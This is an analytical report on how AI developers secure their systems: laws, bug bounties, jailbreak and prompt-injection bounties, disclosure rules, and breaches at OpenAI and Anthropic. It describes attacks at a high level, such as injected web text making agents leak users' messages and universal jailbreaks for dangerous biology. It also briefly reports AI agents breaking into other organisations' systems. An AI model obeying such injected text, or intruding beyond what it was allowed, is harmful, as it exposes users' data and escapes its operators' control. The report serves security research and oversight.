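Unlike a company's own policy, a law gives an official the power to demand answers and sets a penalty for violations. But none of the rules below requires a particular security level, such as SL3.

| Rule | Security duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must resist tampering, poisoned data and hostile inputs | Set in another article | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
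| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish, and follow, their practices for securing unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
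| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers security | 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, lending or running critical infrastructure. It comes closest to treating security as part of safety because it requires cybersecurity alongside accuracy and robustness, and lists poisoned training data among the attacks to guard against. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the duties for these systems, so they do not yet apply.

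Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to have "adequate" cybersecurity, but what counts as adequate is open to argument. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show that they comply with Article 55 in another way.

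California's law makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't. This gives companies a reason to use vague wording, since a framework with few firm commitments is hard to violate.

Companies can also choose which of their promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own sections on security and on reporting critical safety incidents, is also separate from its Preparedness Framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has accused it of being the first to create such a weaker substitute, in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Theft would matter most for the models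 Anthropic uses internally, and Calvin objects that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on them.

The American definition of an incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copied a model and quietly kept it would not trigger that provision. The May 2025 change to Grok's instructions would not have triggered it either, because it altered a prompt rather than the weights, and nobody was hurt. Officials would therefore often learn of a theft under this rule only after the stolen model had harmed someone, too late to prepare. The European code's five-day rule is much more useful for early warning.

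The penalties differ just as much. A fine of $1 million is about 1.3 per cent of the $78 million RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4, so it would hardly change a large developer's security budget. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million. Still, even a small fine comes with a public finding that the company broke its word, which may worry its customers and investors more than the fine.

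Amodei wants federal law to go further. According to Mathur, he proposes that companies should have to assess security risks before training a new leading model or using it internally, and that regulators should be able to block either step. But thezvi thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law. A more strongly worded federal rule could still leave the public less protected if it removed the states' power to act.

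### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

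The external auditor is the most useful addition to the 2023 commitments, which relied on companies to describe their own security. Companies often said nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likens the auditor to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They could examine how a company protects its weights without publishing the details. The accord's effect will depend on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone else learns the result.

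### Have companies kept their promises?

Wang and colleagues did the first comprehensive study of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company got a point if the researchers found public documents from the company showing that it had done what the indicator described. They searched by hand, used an AI search tool to find more documents, and counted only information they had gathered by the end of 2024.

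The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers.

The 16 companies scored an average of only 17 per cent on protecting weights. This commitment had three indicators, each worth one point: cybersecurity for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore earned about eight of their 15 possible points, so even they documented only about half of what they had promised.

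A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend commitments that fit each company's business.

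Companies have a better reason to withhold details about security than about most other topics. A detailed account of how a developer guards its weights would help a thief. Scores based on what companies publish might therefore rank a careful company below a careless one that describes its security well. Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may lead companies to keep quiet about their defences, but argue that companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

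Anthropic's conduct suggests that they are right. In October 2024 it published a list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, which still appears in Anthropic (2026). Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company would also run an insider threat programme, hire outsiders to simulate attacks and plant fake weights to expose intruders. Publishing this list gives a thief little help, since a competent one would expect most of these controls, and knowing about the fake weights may even make a thief doubt that a stolen file is genuine. The list is relevant to all three indicators, but the plans were non-binding, and a list of controls can't show how well they work.

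Companies also assess their own compliance. Anthropic's review of its policy's first year found several small lapses, including a set of tests that the company finished three days late. More recently, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself, although publishing a goal and a date in advance makes it harder to claim success for whatever gets done. Its policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether they reduced the risk.

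Testing by outsiders would be better evidence, and some already happens. OpenAI hired the security company SpecterOps to attack its corporate, cloud and production systems, according to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). SpecterOps could publish how many serious flaws it found in a year and how many OpenAI had fixed by the end of that year, without describing any that remained unfixed.

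## How do vulnerability programmes work, and what do they find?

A hired testing team like SpecterOps examines the systems its client chooses and stops when the contract ends. A bug bounty is open to anyone, and the company pays only for results, although its staff still have to read every report. AI developers first offered public bounties for flaws in the ordinary software around their models. They attach much tighter conditions to rewards for finding flaws in how the models behave.

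### One report from start to finish

Suppose a student notices that ChatGPT numbers each uploaded file and suspects that changing the number in a request would bring up someone else's file. A version of OpenAI's rules from when the top reward was $20,000 sets out what happens next.

1. She checks the scope, which is the list of systems that outsiders may test.
2. She creates two accounts and tries to open a file from the first while logged in to the second. OpenAI's safe harbour, a promise of protection for research that follows its rules, covers this test. It doesn't cover browsing through strangers' files. If she comes across one, she must stop, report it and delete any copy.
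3. She submits her report through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. She can't attach conditions, and a threat to publish unless OpenAI pays would cost her the safe harbour.
4. OpenAI's security staff carry out triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days.
5. The flaw gets a severity rating on Bugcrowd's standard scale, whose lowest grade, "informational", earns nothing. OpenAI can change the rating at its sole discretion but promises to explain a downgrade.
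6. Engineers fix the flaw. OpenAI promises to do this "in a timely manner" and sets itself no deadline.
7. OpenAI pays her a sum that depends on the severity. It also credits her if she was the first to report the flaw and her report led to a change in code or settings.
8. She keeps the details secret until OpenAI lets her publish them, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

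The last step is an example of coordinated disclosure. She waits to publish because attackers could otherwise use the flaw before OpenAI fixed it. Publishing eventually lets other companies learn from the mistake, and the prospect of publication puts pressure on OpenAI to repair it. OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days but doesn't guarantee it, so a researcher who is still waiting after that can't publish without breaking the rules.

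Her flaw would probably not appear in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI is authorised to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but it generally doesn't do so for flaws on its servers, which would include this one. This is because a CVE entry helps people find out that they need to update their software, and users have nothing to update when OpenAI repairs a server. As a result, outsiders see few of the flaws that researchers find in a service like ChatGPT.

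### OpenAI's rewards since 2023

Most rewards in the original programme ranged from $200 to $6,500, with up to $20,000 for exceptional discoveries. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000. A promotion that ran until the end of April that year also doubled the usual range to between $400 and $13,000 for flaws like the student's, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

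The next increase came on 2 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000, so the new maximum comes entirely from bonuses:

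$$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = 171{,}925$$

According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, the first two multipliers are 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The last is a loyalty bonus for researchers in 31337, the highest tier of a new scheme. The article doesn't state the size of this multiplier, but dividing the total by the other factors gives exactly 1.15.

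Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* also reports that the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. This matches the new base of $30,000 multiplied by the same three factors, which gives $51,577.50. Both examples are OpenAI's illustrations, not sums it has paid.

Few people will qualify for every bonus. A newcomer who finds an exceptional flaw in an old feature and reports it perfectly can expect about $115,000, assuming the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing. The increase matters more for serious but not exceptional flaws. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. That should include the $5,000 it paid Parameter Labs for the flaw that exposed private conversations, if the new ranges would have paid more.

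### What the counts measure

The day after OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme, Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had identified 14 vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $1,287.50. By mid-June, more than 4,500 researchers had signed up and the programme had accepted 50 vulnerabilities, about one for every 90 researchers, with an average payout of about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*.

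The total reached 209 by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later it was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Within days it had risen to 417. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives an average payout of $590.95 over the preceding three months.

The programme therefore took almost two years to reward its first 209 flaws and only one more year to reward the next 200. The number of flaws that researchers report is roughly $F = Nq$, where $N$ is the number of flaws that exist and $q$ is the chance that somebody finds and reports a given one. If OpenAI halved $N$ while better tools and higher rewards tripled $q$, reports would still rise by half. Only $F$ is public, so the faster pace of rewards doesn't show that OpenAI's products became less secure.

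The falling average is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps few serious flaws remained, or perhaps the people able to find them spent their time on better-paid programmes. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, told The Record in 2023 that the early response was "noisy" and drew many people who weren't yet finding critical problems. He also thought OpenAI had fewer systems exposed to the internet than, say, an old car company that had acquired other firms over decades. A low count from a company with few exposed systems doesn't mean that its engineers are more careful.

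Duplicate reports would reveal more than totals do about how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two groups search separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is $40 \times 30 / 12 = 100$. Together the groups have found 58, so about 42 remain. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but obvious flaws tend to appear on both lists, so the true number is probably higher. Outsiders would need records of who found what to make even this rough estimate for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's public total counts only rewarded flaws.

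A bounty also can't test the methods that its rules forbid. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public programme excludes physical intrusion, phishing and attacks that involve an insider. These exclusions are reasonable, since no company wants thousands of strangers trying to bribe its staff or break into its buildings. But RAND's experts listed bribery and break-ins among the ways to steal a model's weights, and a spy wouldn't be bound by the exclusions. A long list of repaired website flaws is therefore very little evidence about the security of the weights, though it is good evidence about the website.

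### How Anthropic's and Google's programmes differ

Anthropic runs its public programme through HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd. Much of the process is the same as OpenAI's, including acknowledgement within three business days. But while OpenAI pays extra for flaws in recent features, Anthropic treats a product released as a beta or research preview as "non-core" for its first month, which presumably means lower rewards. Developers expect faults in a beta and are often already fixing them, so Anthropic avoids paying full rewards for faults it would soon have found anyway. However, users are exposed from the first day, and OpenAI's bonus is better suited to protecting them.

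A programme's scope can also determine who is responsible for a risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under Anthropic's policy, this risk is the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on and isn't a vulnerability, so the programme wouldn't count it as a bug even if a researcher demonstrated real damage to users.

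Google's programmes are much larger. 24tv.ua's *Пользователи сами виноваты* reports that the company paid a record $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, or roughly $24,000 each. At OpenAI's recent average, its first 417 rewards would have cost about $246,000 over three years. Google has far more to protect, including phones and a browser, which could explain the gap. Its highest reward, $1.5 million, is for an attack that takes over the security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the owner and persists on the device. HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million* reports that Google raised this reward from $1 million while lowering its top rewards for Chrome.

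Google has also gone further in letting outsiders read what researchers find, not just count their rewards. Under the policy in *Expanding Transparency*, Google's main programme will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits. The policy excludes special events, which may involve unreleased products. A $10,000 threshold would also reveal very little at a company where the average reward is $591.

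### Flaws in a model's behaviour

In 2023 OpenAI's bug bounty excluded nearly everything its models wrote. Jailbreaks, harmful instructions, malicious code and invented facts earned no reward, and users had to report them through a separate form. OpenAI argued that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can fix the student's flaw by adding a check that the file belongs to the person requesting it. A jailbreak usually has no such fix, because a developer can train the model to refuse one wording and a slightly different wording may still work.

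That is a good reason not to handle jailbreaks like website bugs, but it doesn't affect how dangerous they are. A model that explains how to spread a disease could do far more harm than a page that reveals somebody's billing address. The exclusion had two exceptions. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to model research that followed its policy, and said it might "in some very limited cases" reward academic papers on model safety or on the disclosure of weights.

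OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It accepts several kinds of problem that the security bounty might turn away:

- text from a third party that takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful;
- an OpenAI agent that performs forbidden actions on the company's website on a large scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm;
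- model output that reveals OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning;
- ways to get round account bans, trust checks and controls on automated use.

Some of these protect OpenAI at least as much as its users. Rivals who want to distil a model would value its reasoning, and the operators of fraudulent accounts need ways round the account checks. But bans are also a safeguard against misuse, and they accomplish little if a banned person can quickly return.

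OpenAI's programme still excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat what any search engine would find. As in 2023, a flaw must also have a clear remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This requirement is hard to apply to prompt injection, for which nobody has a complete fix. In practice, the programme can pay for the discovery of a particular way of getting data out, such as a link that ChatGPT wrongly trusts, but not for the discovery that models are easily misled.

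The maximum reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible flaw reported with clear steps to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Quinn found that the first two rewards averaged $500. How much a finding can earn at OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how the attack works:

| Finding | Where it belongs | Highest base reward |
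|---|---|---|
| A server flaw lets strangers read users' messages | Security Bug Bounty | $100,000 |
| Text on a web page makes agents send out users' messages, at least half the time | Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 |
| One prompt gets the model to answer a whole set of dangerous biology questions | Private biology bounty, for accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| A prompt makes the model insult the user | Feedback form | Nothing |

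The first two findings could do the same harm to the same people. OpenAI can argue that the server flaw works every time, while an agent attack may fail. But that hardly justifies a maximum reward more than 13 times as high for the server flaw, especially since an agent with access to a mailbox can leak more than a chat history.

### The 50 per cent rule

An attack that hijacks an agent must succeed at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. A threshold makes sense because models don't always respond the same way, and engineers can't easily study an attack they can't reproduce. But the programme's announcement doesn't state how many trials a researcher has to run, and with few trials the result depends a good deal on luck.

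Suppose an attack really works 30 per cent of the time and the researcher tries it ten times. The chance of at least five successes is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.15$$

About one such attack in seven would therefore appear to meet the threshold. Running five separate sets of ten trials and reporting only the best would raise the chance to about 56 per cent. By contrast, an attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent has about a 17 per cent chance of missing the threshold in ten trials.

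More trials make lucky results less likely. With 20 trials, the chance that an attack with a 30 per cent success rate succeeds in at least half of them drops to about 5 per cent, and with 100 it is less than one in 10,000. OpenAI could set a minimum number of trials, require researchers to report every trial, or repeat the test itself. Its staff may well repeat tests during triage, which would catch many lucky results, but researchers can't know from the announcement what standard staff will apply.

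Even with better statistics, an attack well below the threshold can still do great harm if it reaches many agents. OpenAI can consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case, but attackers can exploit a flaw whether or not OpenAI makes an exception for it. A threshold based on the number of people at risk would match the harm better, although it would be harder to apply than a percentage.

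### Private bounties for dangerous biology

Developers pay for some jailbreaks, mostly through private programmes that concentrate on biological weapons. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many different harmful questions. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) announced rewards of up to $15,000 for one, in a programme that also covered other weapons and cyber-attacks. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 to people who tested its filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release. Its ongoing programme pays up to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted participants get free access to a version of Claude with the latest filters and a set of harmful biology questions to try.

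OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) similarly offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten biology and chemistry questions set by the programme, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first team to do this with several prompts would get $10,000. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its later biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the main reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

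These programmes avoid much of the difficulty that OpenAI described in 2023. A fixed list of questions replaces a vague complaint about behaviour with a goal that a participant either achieves or doesn't. Developers can also adjust filters outside the model after a successful attack, so a report can lead to a definite change even if the model stays the same.

But someone trying to make a weapon may need only two of the ten answers, and they can spend weeks getting each one with a different trick. Both companies partly address this, since OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success and Anthropic adjusts its payments to how detailed and accurate the answers are. Even so, a year without a winner would show that universal jailbreaks are hard for the participants to find, but someone might still be able to get dangerous help from the model.

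### Are the rewards too low?

Punto Informatico described OpenAI's rewards before November 2026 as rather low compared with its competitors', citing the $5,000 that Parameter Labs received. The average reward of $591 supports the complaint. Someone who spends 40 hours on a flaw that earns this amount makes about $15 an hour, or about $11 if a quarter of their reports are duplicates that earn nothing, and skilled security researchers can find better-paid work.

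A company has to make the search worth researchers' time, but it doesn't have to match what a criminal would pay, because many researchers would never sell to one, and some want the credit or enjoy the work. The November increase was a serious response for critical flaws, since the reward in OpenAI's own example rose almost eightfold. It did much less for agents. As Pogorelec and Clubic describe it, the announcement didn't raise the $7,500 maximum for safety flaws, even though agents are gaining more access to people's affairs than OpenAI's other products.

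Higher rewards attract more weak reports as well as more good ones, and money spent on bounties can't be spent on engineers who might have prevented the flaws. The average reward can also be misleading, because a programme that rewards many minor findings will have a low average even if it pays generously for serious ones.

### Secrecy

The biology programmes have the strictest confidentiality terms. OpenAI's agreement for the 2025 bounty covered every prompt, answer and finding. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its permission, even after it has fixed the problem. The ban also covers details of the filters and information about the models they tested.

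There are strong reasons to keep the jailbreak prompts and test questions secret. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model, and the questions point towards dangerous knowledge. But the terms also restrict publishing results. A participant who found three universal jailbreaks in a week couldn't publish that number without permission, although it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The people who know most about how well the filters work therefore can't contradict the company if it exaggerates. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep the prompts secret but let participants publish how many jailbreaks they found and how long the repairs took.

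The public programmes are less restrictive. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting a similar flaw to another company. But it asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives them written permission. The policy sets no deadline or target for giving that permission, whereas OpenAI's includes a target. In 2023 The Record noted that OpenAI wasn't publishing information about any of the flaws researchers had reported through Bugcrowd.

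### How much protection a safe harbour gives

A safe harbour is one company's promise about its own conduct. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that is, in its "sole determination", in good faith and within its rules. The promise doesn't mention account bans, so a researcher who lost access to Claude for sending it suspicious requests would have no protection under that clause and couldn't continue the research.

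Researchers may also face action from third parties. HotHardware reported in 2025 that OpenAI wouldn't commit to defending or compensating them if that happened. This matters more for agents than for websites. For example, a researcher might test whether a planted email can hijack ChatGPT when it is connected to a mailbox. Even if she uses only her own accounts, the mailbox runs on another company's servers, and OpenAI can't give permission on that company's behalf. The Safety Bug Bounty requires anyone who tests such connections through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software, to comply with the other company's terms.

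Researchers who study model behaviour may also be unsure whether a safe harbour protects them. OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules explicitly extend the safe harbour to model research, although the programme doesn't pay for it. Anthropic's public policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email. Its safe harbour covers those who "research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with this Policy", and it is unclear whether that includes jailbreaks. Anthropic probably doesn't want to sue someone who sends it a useful report, but a cautious university lawyer may want a clearer assurance before approving a project.

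Companies have reason to keep some discretion, because if the promise covered everyone who claimed to be doing research, it would also protect a thief who made that claim. Anthropic's detailed guidelines also help honest researchers, who can see in advance that they should take no more data than they need to prove the flaw. A company could still make the promise firmer without protecting thieves, for example by letting an independent person decide disputes over good faith and by agreeing to restore accounts that its filters closed by mistake.

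### Reports written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. curl, a popular open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them generated with AI. Intel stopped paying cash rewards in September, according to 24tv.ua. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the pause to a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed the reviewers.

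Google's pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. The company still accepted reports about attacks through the software supply chain and paid up to $15,000 for patches, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that Google had warned of the surge in reports months earlier, in March, the same year it praised AI for making bug hunting easier.

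False reports do harm because each one takes a person's time to check. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week and receives ten genuine ones. If 40 false reports also arrive, the team can check everything and find all ten genuine flaws. If 490 false reports arrive, it can check only a tenth of the reports, so if the false ones look convincing, it will find one genuine flaw a week on average. The other nine stay open, perhaps long enough for an attacker to find them.

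Programmes responded to AI-written reports mainly by making researchers prove their claims. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close false or theoretical reports from AI tools and automated scanners. OpenAI pays a 15 per cent bonus for a reliable demonstration, although Clubic notes that the company didn't explicitly present the bonus as a response to AI-written reports. Google moved reward money towards Android and Chrome flaws that are harder for automated tools to detect.

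Requiring a demonstration shifts the work of checking back to the sender, where it should be when reports take almost no effort to send. It also excludes some honest people, such as a user who notices a stranger's file in her account but doesn't know how to reproduce the problem. A program that generates reports can learn to generate demonstrations too, which leaves the problem of duplicates. Google received 15 times as many duplicate reports in 2026 as in 2023, and the average report was three times as long.

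Banning AI outright would be a mistake, because it also finds real flaws. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to search open-source software, and has people review the results before it reports them. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of these vulnerabilities, or about 12 per cent. Some of the others had probably been disclosed only recently, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, maintainers, who are often volunteers, evidently can't fix flaws as fast as a model can find them.

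### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

If many people with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, and a long period of secrecy protects users less than it used to. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore shortened the time other organisations get before Anthropic publishes a flaw it has found in their software, from 90 days to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. The new limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027.

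Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the team will cut the deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It will give minor flaws no extra time because it believes severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw.

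The change risks making more flaws public before anyone has repaired them. Anthropic accepts that it could put more pressure on maintainers, and offers a patch or workaround with its reports where it can. It will also agree to longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. For serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit, it gave maintainers another 30 days. These concessions are sensible, but a volunteer with 40 open reports may need help from another programmer more than extra patches, which also take time to review.

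The new deadlines don't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. From January, volunteers who maintain free software will have 30 days to deal with a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it. A researcher who finds an equally serious flaw in Claude's website still has to wait for Anthropic's written permission to publish it. Anthropic controls its own servers and employs security engineers, so it should find a 30-day limit easier to meet than the volunteers will.

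## How well have AI developers protected their own systems?

Bug bounties are meant to find flaws before anyone exploits them. Outsiders have still broken into OpenAI and Anthropic, and a jury has convicted a former Google employee of stealing secrets that their job gave them access to. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic also got into other organisations' computers.

### Break-ins from outside

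In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters, whose November 2026 investigation NDTV republished, that the intruder had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. That limits the breach, but it also means staff had discussed the company's best model where every colleague could read about it. The press did not learn of the intrusion until 2024, when Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* was among the articles that covered it.

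In May 2026, attackers stole credentials from OpenAI without targeting it specifically. They had put malware into TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and it infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware used those employees' access to get into some of the company's code repositories, and the attackers took "limited credential material" but no code. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data, its products or its intellectual property.

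The same repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Someone who stole one could try to pass off malware as an OpenAI program. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June. It was already rolling out protections in phases that would have blocked the infected download, but the two devices hadn't received them yet.

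On 25 July 2026 researchers from Hacktron got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. The researchers started from OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, and a misconfigured login let them go further. To prove they had reached OpenAI's private code, they submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they then stopped without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it and paid them $6,500.

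The researchers used a version of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic configures for authorised security work. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had failed to write a working attack on the forum. The attack became possible with Opus 5, which left OpenAI less time to patch the weakness.

Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup, told Anthropic in early October 2026 that it had broken into the company's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations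 with Claude.

Anthropic detected some of this activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps, according to a summary by Inc. Russia of The Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data.

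Both sides had something to gain, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, offered a more useful opinion. He read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but he also said the whole industry struggles with third-party applications connected to company systems.

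In all four cases the intruders got in through something ordinary: a chat service, a software library, a forum or an office application. None of them is known to have come near a model's weights, so the cases are poor evidence about the security levels that RAND defined for weights. They do cast doubt on RAND's classification of attackers by people, time and money, because AI now does some of the people's work. Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without success before their agents found a way in within 12 hours. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had first attacked Anthropic's own software and the agents succeeded against its suppliers' software. Still, a small team with good agents may now belong one class higher than its headcount suggests.

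### Employees who need no break-in

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Federal agents had arrested him in March 2024. Reuters reported that he took documents and did not mention model weights. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect the kind of know-how he stole.

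OpenAI's case is more recent, and no court has ruled on it. In October 2026 the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national charged with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper there. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI dismissed him.

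According to the filing, the engineer also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, a tool that makes employees more productive also helped a spy. It would have answered without checking why he wanted the itineraries, whereas a colleague might have become suspicious.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", so anyone with access could look up details of projects unrelated to their own work. Reuters' sources described the monorepo as dense and complicated. That may once have put off some attackers, but an AI agent can read through all of it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor any model's weights.

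### The warnings at OpenAI

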